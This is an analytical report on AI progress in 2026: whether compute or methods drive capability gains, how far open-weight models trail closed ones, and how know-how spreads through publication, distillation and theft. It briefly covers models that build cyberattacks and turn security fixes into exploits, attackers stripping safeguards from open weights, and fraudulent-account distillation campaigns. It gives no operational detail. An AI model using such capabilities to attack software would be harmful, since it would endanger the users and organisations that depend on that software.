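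In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A reply there adds that because Kaplan said only "most", the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

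This shows that a company could advance the frontier in 2026 with less than a fortieth of the compute that outsiders attributed to GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. It doesn't prove that estimate wrong, since OpenAI trained GPT-4.5.

If GPT-4.5 really took 10²⁶ operations and β stays the same, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 1.7, and the unexplained −1.3 almost disappears. Compute then accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement instead of all of it. If the compute estimate was only ten times too high, compute's share is about 84%.

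An error that affects all of a company's models distorts the estimate of that company's efficiency more than an error in a single model does. If outsiders estimate Anthropic's compute at three times its true value for every model, the regression makes Anthropic look only a third as efficient as it is, and attributes gains from its unpublished methods to computing power.

Overestimates for the largest models would also make β too small, which would partly offset the error. The results may show this effect. Among the major developers, ten times more compute adds 1.10 to the log-odds in the smaller half of their models but only 0.47 in the larger half, though real diminishing returns could produce the same pattern. With a β of 0.47, compute again contributes only 1.7 to the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5.

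Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models and still found that scale mattered most. This supports their conclusion for open models, but the repeat analysis leaves out the companies whose figures are in doubt. Compute was probably still the largest cause of progress at the frontier between 2022 and early 2025, though the estimate of 80 to 90% looks too high. The dataset also leaves out reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Adding them made frontier progress less dependent on scale.

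Kaplan goes further, saying algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He can see Anthropic's real figures, which no outsider can, but he also works for a company that is about to sell shares and benefits from a reputation for superior methods. McCandlish says Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but concedes it doesn't have their data. He also wants regulation to start at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, which would cover more of Anthropic's own models, so the disclosure doesn't simply serve the company's interests.

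### Data against model design

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran an experiment to measure how much of the improvement in methods comes from data. They took a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

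Six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Because the two factors multiply, a logarithmic scale is the fair way to divide the credit:

ln 12.0 / (ln 12.0 + ln 3.7) = 2.48 / 3.79 ≈ 0.66

Better data and better recipes together produced a 44-fold gain, or roughly 1.9 times a year, and about two-thirds of it came from data. The two kinds of improvement were nearly independent, so a developer with good data could benefit from it without the matching recipe.

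The datasets changed a great deal in those years. OpenWebText, from 2019, contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on far larger collections of web pages. Its makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

Patel and Han are cautious about applying their result to large models, because their own models used about a millionth of the compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A small model has little room to store what it learns, so good filtering helps it a lot, whereas a large model can absorb plenty of mediocre text and may do worse if filtering leaves it too little. Much research on the models themselves has gone into making larger runs possible, for instance by preventing instability, and a test at 10¹⁹ operations would not show most of that benefit. The balance at the frontier could therefore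 be quite different from two-thirds to one-third.

The experiment also used only public material, which any follower could have had for free, so it doesn't show how much better the private datasets at OpenAI or Anthropic are. Secrecy about data may become less useful. Patel and Han cite a remark by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error. A rival with good models and enough chips for the trials could then find its own filters.

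### After pretraining, and OpenAI's sudden acceleration

Neither study covers the large-scale reinforcement learning that has shaped models since late 2024. With it, a company could evidently take the lead in capability without having the best pretrained model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

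Recent progress in pretraining is harder to interpret. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Perplexity therefore used to drop by 2% a year and now drops by 14%. Radar Digital reports that their estimate of a sevenfold acceleration has a range of four to ten times.

Capability indices show no comparable jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR suggested on 5 December. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so a strong base model may gain less from long reasoning than a weaker one. Loss would then improve faster than final scores. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

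The acceleration could come from AI speeding up research, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a more ordinary cause: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. On this account, OpenAI applied the improvements it had accumulated and then quickly used the larger clusters it had already built. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

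The timing fits well, but gw admits that this doesn't prove the explanation. If the explanation is right, much of the acceleration was a delayed gain from compute and ordinary research, which OpenAI can't repeat every year. The test text may also exaggerate the change. It comes from OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more code would do better on it without improving equally at other tasks.

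The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), compares OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on Epoch AI's index in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup might therefore have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI, rather than from AI speeding up its research.

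If so, a top company can take about a year to exploit a method fully, even when the idea is public. DeepSeek explained how to train a reasoning model in January 2025, and Anthropic released one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next month. The rest of the delay would have to come from building tasks, infrastructure and computing capacity. The data on each company are sparse, though, and Anthropic could have sped up for several reasons at once.

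### What a secret is worth in compute

The value of a secret depends on how fast methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this rate. They put 179 models on one capability scale, using results from 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

capability = k ln C + b

where k is the benefit from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each with its own fixed recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

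exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This central estimate depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50.

With a sixfold gain each year, a company whose methods are m months ahead of its rivals' has an advantage worth

6^(m/12)

times as much compute. Three months of secrecy are worth a factor of 1.6, and six months a factor of 2.4. This assumes that the company keeps all its new methods secret and that rivals discover none of them. A single method would be worth less, unless it happened to account for most of that period's progress.

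Other estimates of yearly progress give quite different values:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 3 months of secrecy | 6 months of secrecy | Secrecy needed to match 10 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 | 1.7 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 2.4 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 | 7.7 | 7 months |

The usual estimate from work on models up to 2023 is a threefold gain a year, which roughly matches the shared progress of about 3.4 times a year that Mertens and colleagues found. The highest figures, 16 to 60 times a year, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty. The paper measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025, including gains after pretraining.

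A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that some of the starting models, such as Grok 3, had used a great deal of compute to make up for poor methods, so any competent follower could match them with far less. The objection is convincing as far as the leaders are concerned, since catching up with an inefficient company is easier than catching up with OpenAI or Anthropic. Sixfold is a reasonable middle value, but the evidence would also support threefold or twelvefold.

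Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, valued secrets much more highly. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that the leading companies' algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, and that poor security would let China obtain them. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a company would have to keep its advances completely secret for 15 months to gain a tenfold advantage and for 31 months to gain a hundredfold one.

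The best-documented test of Aschenbrenner's claim came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1 but kept its training method secret. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the change to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though such models cost more to run. So Aschenbrenner was roughly right about that secret's value, but the advantage didn't last, because DeepSeek published a working method four months after o1 appeared. OpenAI or Anthropic may have kept other methods secret for longer, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

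Anthropic's behaviour suggests that it still has valuable secrets. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research there, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A company has good reason to redact too much, so the redactions are weak evidence of how large its advantage is.

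### Methods that need a large computer

Ho and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by training models of up to 29 million parameters with and without well-known improvements. Earlier work had found that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, using their own experiments and published estimates for the remaining improvements.

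Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two methods that save more compute in larger runs. The more important is the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. Extending this trend to the larger models of 2023 gives a factor of 352. The other method is a rule for dividing compute between more parameters and more data, which improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7. Together, the two methods account for 88% of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

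The result is extrapolated from very small experiments to runs about a million times larger, so it depends on the accuracy of the measured trend. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. If it holds, though, secret methods are worth much less to a developer with little compute, which could learn every method the leader had found in the past year and still gain much less than a factor of six.

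A poorer company could have trouble finding methods that excel in large runs, because they may look mediocre in small tests. Google published both of the major advances, so a company can publish a method and still benefit from it more than its poorer rivals.

The finding also matters for limits on compute. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues assumes that methods would keep improving about threefold a year under a cap. If the largest gains appear only in large runs, a cap would slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use, and stay effective for longer.

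Compute also helps companies find methods, by letting them run experiments. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 30 to 70 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost $60 million to $140 million at $2 an hour. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. One such run would therefore cost around 1% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, but a great deal also goes into experiments.

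Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A company with ten times its rival's research compute and the same amount of labour, including work by AI, would improve its methods 2.8 times as fast. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half once the growth in research compute is included, because Anthropic would have needed to run more experiments to use the extra labour.

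Kaplan's claim that better methods drove most recent progress is compatible with a lead that rests on chips, because finding those methods can take a lot of compute. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A small final training run shows only that a model can be trained with little compute once the method is known. The company may have used many times as much compute to find the method.

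### Why sharing a method may not help the follower catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examined whether developers with little compute can make up for it with better methods. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. A new method that doubles every developer's efficiency would leave a tenfold gap unchanged. A method helps a follower catch up only if it helps developers with little compute more than the others.

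Epoch AI considers three ways this might happen:

- **Inventing better methods.** Scarcity pushes developers like DeepSeek to save compute and take risks with new designs. But the richer companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more, and they developed many of the most important methods, including reasoning models.
- **Copying the leaders' methods.** This saves research costs, but a follower still has to find out what works and then train a new model, while the leader moves on. The leaders can copy followers too, especially when those publish their models.
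- **Training on the leaders' outputs.** This does favour followers, because the leader has already paid for the stronger model. Epoch AI guesses that it could reduce the compute a follower needs several times over, but probably not tenfold.

Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete fully at the frontier. It calls its evidence limited, and the estimate for distillation is little more than an informed guess. But the reasoning explains how Chinese developers can have excellent public methods and still be behind. It also supports Amodei's emphasis on chip controls, since a larger compute gap would be harder to close with borrowed methods.

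That argument concerns the gap between leader and follower, but some dangers depend on an absolute level of capability. Suppose that a model capable of severe cyberattacks takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and a follower has enough computing power for only 10²⁵. If training becomes six times as efficient each year for both, the follower doesn't gain on the leader, but after about 15 months it can train that model too. If the leader kept its new methods secret and the follower's efficiency only tripled each year, the follower would need about 25 months. Sharing a method can therefore make a dangerous capability spread sooner, even if the leader stays just as far ahead.

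## How far behind the followers are

By most measurements, the best open-weight models are three to eight months behind the best closed ones. The range is wide because researchers use different tests and count from different dates. Estimates for the same model can differ by six months.

### Reading a lag off two curves

Raschka uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index puts models from different years on one scale. One curve shows, for each day, the best score of any closed model that the public could use, and separate points mark the open-weight models. To find an open model's lag, Raschka takes its score, goes back along the closed curve to the first day a closed model reached that score, and counts the days in between. On 3 December 2026 this gave:

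| Model | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 368 | the closed leader itself | none |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5, on 9 June | 177 days |

The lag depends on which date it is counted to. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days passed before Raschka measured again. Willison reported that customers could use the model through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, and counting to that day gives a lag of 52 days.

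The top closed-model score rises in steps, so a small difference in score can mean a large difference in lag. Ergo scored 14 points lower than K3.1 Pro and was 84 days further behind. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the top closed-model score rose about 30 points in ten weeks. At that rate, 14 points would add only about a month of lag.

Lags at launch have varied a lot. Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which applies a similar method to another Artificial Analysis index, puts the widest gap at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, and the narrowest at 2.2 months, for V4-Pro. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a trend line about six months ahead and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December,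 but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date.

### Two months or eight

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the same V4-Pro about eight months behind. It tested models in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and treated them like students sitting an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

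pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(δⱼ − θᵢ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance of solving a task that V4-Pro solves half the time. The closed model with the score closest to V4-Pro's was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

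DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Some of CAISI's scores show how both comparisons can be honest:

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
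| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles, public) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

Part of the explanation must be that the mathematics tests have become too easy. When every good model scores above 90%, a test can't show how much better the best one is. DeepSeek may also have tuned its model to public tests, deliberately or by training on web pages that contain the answers. That would help explain why V4-Pro did badly on PortBench, which is hard to tune for because CAISI built it and keeps it private. It wouldn't explain why V4-Pro also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public.

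*How far behind are open models?*, a larger comparison, supports the same conclusion. It collected about 110 results on 17 benchmarks in the spring of 2026 and found that open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Because benchmarks become less useful over time, SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* compares models on different benchmarks for each era.

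Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, also did worse in outside tests than its developer claimed. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, and overall about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on the mathematics tests without a special prompt that Z.ai supplied.

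Epoch AI's general index falls between the extremes, with an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Private and unusual tests are probably the better guide to how a model copes with work its developer didn't prepare it for, so the open models of spring 2026 were more likely six to eight months behind than two or three. Moonshot's later models may well have narrowed the gap. When the company released K3 in July, Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine.

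### Cybersecurity

Governments watch the lag in hacking skills most closely, since attackers can remove the safeguards from any model whose weights they have. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

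K3 looked much less impressive on cyber tasks than on general indexes. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In a separate test on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best models took full control of the program in about 20 cases and K3 in none. But attackers can try more than once, and K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

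On 17 September, CAISI published a newer US government assessment, this one of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work at Anthropic and compare GLM-5.3 with their company's Claude Mythos Preview, which was announced about five months earlier as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. They find that GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warnings about Chinese open models, but its comparison implies a lag close to Barry's.

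The lag of five or six months gave defenders useful time. Anthropic had let only selected organisations use Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By late October, Epoch AI had shown that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 per attack, before users received the update.

### Gaps among the closed leaders

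The leading American companies are so close that their order depends on the month and the task. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave OpenAI's best model 60 points on its Intelligence Index, and Google's and Anthropic's 57 each. The best open-weight models, from Moonshot and Xiaomi, had 54, which put them as far behind Google and Anthropic as those two were behind OpenAI.

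By late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 58. K3.1 Pro had 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's own Fable 5.1 had 53 each. Artificial Analysis revises this index, so April and October scores are not comparable. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro only tied with Fable 5.1, so even two indexes from the same company can differ on which model is ahead.

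In CAISI's July results, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 57% to 41% at building attacks from known flaws, while GPT-5.5 won 71% to 66% on the hacking puzzles. If Anthropic or OpenAI slowed down alone, an American company would probably be the first to overtake it.

### Models that nobody outside can test

All these comparisons use release dates, but a developer can have a model long before outsiders do. Suppose that the leader keeps a finished model to itself for hₗ months before release, and the follower keeps its own for hբ months. Then

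lag between completion dates = lag between release dates + hₗ − hբ

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so hₗ, the leader's delay between training and release, was about seven months. If a follower had released an equal model a year after GPT-4's release, one month after finishing training, it would have been 12 months behind by release date but 18 months behind by the date training ended.

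Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores earlier with private models. For example, a curve of publicly available models omits Mythos Preview, whose release was restricted. Such releases make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. Followers can hold models back too, but an open-weight developer that wants attention has less reason to wait, so public figures probably understate the lag.

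### GPT-3: a published recipe that took two years

In May 2020, OpenAI published most of its method for training GPT-3, but outside researchers could not get the weights of a comparable model until two years later.

Google's sister company DeepMind was much faster. It finished training Gopher, a model of 280 billion parameters, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. DeepMind didn't announce Gopher until December 2021, so anyone going by release dates alone would think it had taken a year and a half. South Korea's Naver and Israel's AI21 Labs announced models of roughly GPT-3's size in May and August 2021, but didn't release the weights.

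Getting chips was the main obstacle for developers without a large company behind them. Volunteers founded EleutherAI in July 2020 to reproduce GPT-3. In February 2022 they released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size, trained on 96 chips that a cloud company had lent them. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) concluded that access to compute mattered most in the spread of models like GPT-3, followed by engineering expertise.

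Meta had the chips and OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, but still struggled to train OPT-175B, a model it designed to match GPT-3. Over two months on 992 chips, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. When the loss shot up, they went back to an earlier copy of the model and lowered the learning rate. OpenAI's paper gave the learning rate used for GPT-3, but little help with fixing a failing run. Meta released OPT-175B to researchers in May 2022 and published its engineers' logbook.

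Two months later, an international group of volunteers and researchers released BLOOM, a model of the same size that anyone could download. The French state had given them about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer.

### o1: a secret that lasted four months

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning and that results kept improving with more training and more thinking time, but it withheld the algorithm and the tasks, and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek demonstrated a reasoning model ten weeks later. It published R1, with its weights and method, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, which is the lag given on Raschka's list.

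DeepSeek's engineers had to find out for themselves how simple the rewards could be. They rewarded their V3 base model only for a correct final answer and for laying out its reasoning in a set format. They showed it no examples of good reasoning, but its score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 the engineers began with a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language.

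They also reported two failed attempts, one to score every step of the reasoning separately and one to search through many possible next steps, as chess programs do. Both methods had seemed plausible explanations of o1, so the report saved other developers from repeating those experiments.

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly above o1's 79.2%, but whether it really caught up is disputed. On the tests in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, R1 fell short of the closed reasoning models, and open models had not matched o1's advance after 11 months.

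### What the two cases say about secrecy

GPT-3's published recipe took two years to spread and o1's secret one took four months, but this doesn't mean secrecy has no effect, because the two tasks were very different. Anyone copying GPT-3 had to pay for all of pretraining and learn to run a thousand chips together. DeepSeek had already done both before it built R1. It put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at $294,000, about a twentieth of the $5.6 million it reported for V3's final training run. It had also published its own reinforcement-learning algorithm seven months before o1 appeared.

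In 2020 many companies also doubted that giant language models were worth the money. By late 2024 it was obvious that they were, and several well-funded developers started work on reasoning models as soon as they saw o1.

OpenAI had also given away a valuable part of the secret by showing that the approach worked. A rival that knows a result is possible, and roughly how someone got it, can stop testing the alternatives. OpenAI had probably had the full method for more than four months when R1 came out. Reuters had reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, which later reports linked to o1. If that link is right, OpenAI kept the method to itself for at least 14 months. It had already announced results for o1's successor, o3, a month before R1.

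Nobody knows how much sooner R1 would have appeared if OpenAI had published everything. The evidence is also biased, because outsiders only learn about a secret once a rival matches it or its owner reveals it. The o1 case shows that capable rivals can match a secret method within months of a product's release if they already have everything else they need. It is much weaker evidence about methods that a company uses internally and never advertises.

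### Why a short lag need not mean a short catch-up time

A follower's lag is the time the leaders took to get from its current level to their own. In early 2026, the average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, and the leaders had gained their latest 8 points in about four months. At the frontier's average pace since 2024, 14 points a year, the same gain would take seven months. OpenAI took about eight months to make a similar gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. When the leaders speed up, followers can fall further behind in capability while their lag in months stays the same.

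A steady lag means that followers have recently kept pace with the leaders, though partly with the leaders' help. The leaders also show followers what to aim for. According to Interconnects, the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks", so open models are always trying to catch up.

But a follower that already has the resources and lacks only a method can catch up much faster than its lag suggests. DeepSeek's V3 was nearly ten months behind the frontier when it came out in December 2024. Less than four weeks later, R1, built on the same base model, was about four months behind, though on a different index. DeepSeek already had the chips, the engineers and a good base model, and was missing one method.

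## How know-how leaves a company

DeepSeek went from nearly ten months behind the frontier to about four months behind once it had the one method it was missing. Followers can pick up such methods by several routes, and a slowdown would narrow some of them more than others. The table lists the routes by how well outsiders can document them, starting with the best documented. Routes near the bottom may still spread a lot of know-how, since people who leak or steal secrets rarely write about it.

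| Route | What crosses | How fast | Can secrecy stop it? | If the leaders slowed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication and open weights | architecture, much of the recipe, sometimes weights | about three months to use in a new model | only for the leader's own work | followers would keep sharing |
| Distillation | behaviour, examples for training | days to collect, weeks or months to use | partly, at a cost to customers | gains would shrink |
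| Independent rediscovery | outlines of architecture and recipe | months | only if no product gives the method away | would continue with fewer hints |
| Staff moves | recipe, failed experiments | weeks | partly | would continue, and more people might leave |
| Theft | weights, code, documents | at once for weights | partly for weights, hardly for ideas | stolen models would stay useful for longer |

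### Publication and open weights

This route is easy to trace because developers often name the rivals they borrow from. DeepSeek credited OpenAI for parts of V4, and Moonshot used DeepSeek's sparse attention in K3.1 Pro. In July, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent US developers were also building products on Chinese open models.

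A developer can read a paper in an afternoon, but using its method in a new model requires a training run, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months. Developers willing to start from someone else's model can avoid that wait by using published weights.

A leading developer can stop publishing its methods, but it can't make others stop. OpenAI and Anthropic already reveal little about their best models, so if those two slowed down, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai would lose few published methods and could still learn from each other.

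Developers might also stop sharing for their own reasons. Zuckerberg wrote an essay in July 2024 called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", yet by early 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing a closed flagship model. Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept the best ones closed since mid-2024. Baidu did the opposite and began publishing weights after R1. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) claimed that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from open models, but Moonshot has since published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro. A developer that draws level with the leaders has more to lose by publishing, so less know-how could spread this way as the followers catch up.

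### What a model's answers can teach

In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, a student model learns to match every probability that its teacher gives to the next token. At each position in a text, training reduces

−Σ pᵥ ln qᵥ

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, pᵥ is the teacher's probability for that token and qᵥ is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "so" 60%, "thus" 30% and "hence" 10%. The student learns that all three words fit, and how well. A customer of a closed model normally sees only the word that the teacher wrote, and the sum shrinks to −ln q for that one word. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, therefore prefers to call today's practice training on synthetic data, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

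A developer collects prompts, has a stronger model answer them, discards the poor answers and trains its own model to predict the rest. Its model picks up behaviour such as how to lay out a proof or when to test a piece of code. The developer doesn't learn the stronger model's architecture or how its makers trained it.

DeepSeek showed how far this can go with its own R1. It trained smaller existing models on about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 4 billion tokens:

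| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model came close to R1 in mathematics after very little training, but the smallest did little better than random guessing on the four-option science test. Distillation requires a student with enough capacity of its own, so a developer still has to build or borrow a good base model.

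Learning from a stronger model may also help less with the hardest problems. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) describes tests on small models, including some with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, that were trained this way. After training, these students solved more problems on the first attempt, but most of the gain came from problems they could already solve if they tried many times. At most an eighth came from problems they had never solved. Larger students might learn more, so this is only suggestive for a model of K3's size.

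A developer at Zyphra, an American company that also distils from other models, writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that such data usually shapes a model's initial behaviour, and that the big improvements come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In that stage a model has to learn from its own attempts, so a follower can't get them from Claude or GPT. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute.

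### Sixteen million conversations with Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The token counts below use Lambert's guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
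| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | reasoning, grading answers against a rubric |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | tool use, coding, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A competitor can evidently start copying a model's behaviour almost as soon as the model is on sale, and MiniMax must have thought the newest model was worth the effort of switching.

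Lambert expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect on V4, but thought the amounts at Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model's later training. For comparison, Olmo 3 learned from about 20 billion tokens of example answers. But volume is only a rough guide to the effect. DeepSeek's share, a few billion tokens, is about as much as it used to teach R1's skills to the smaller models, so a well-chosen set of that size can matter for a particular skill. Some developers have also made their models worse by training on a stronger model's answers, because the new examples clashed with the rest of the data.

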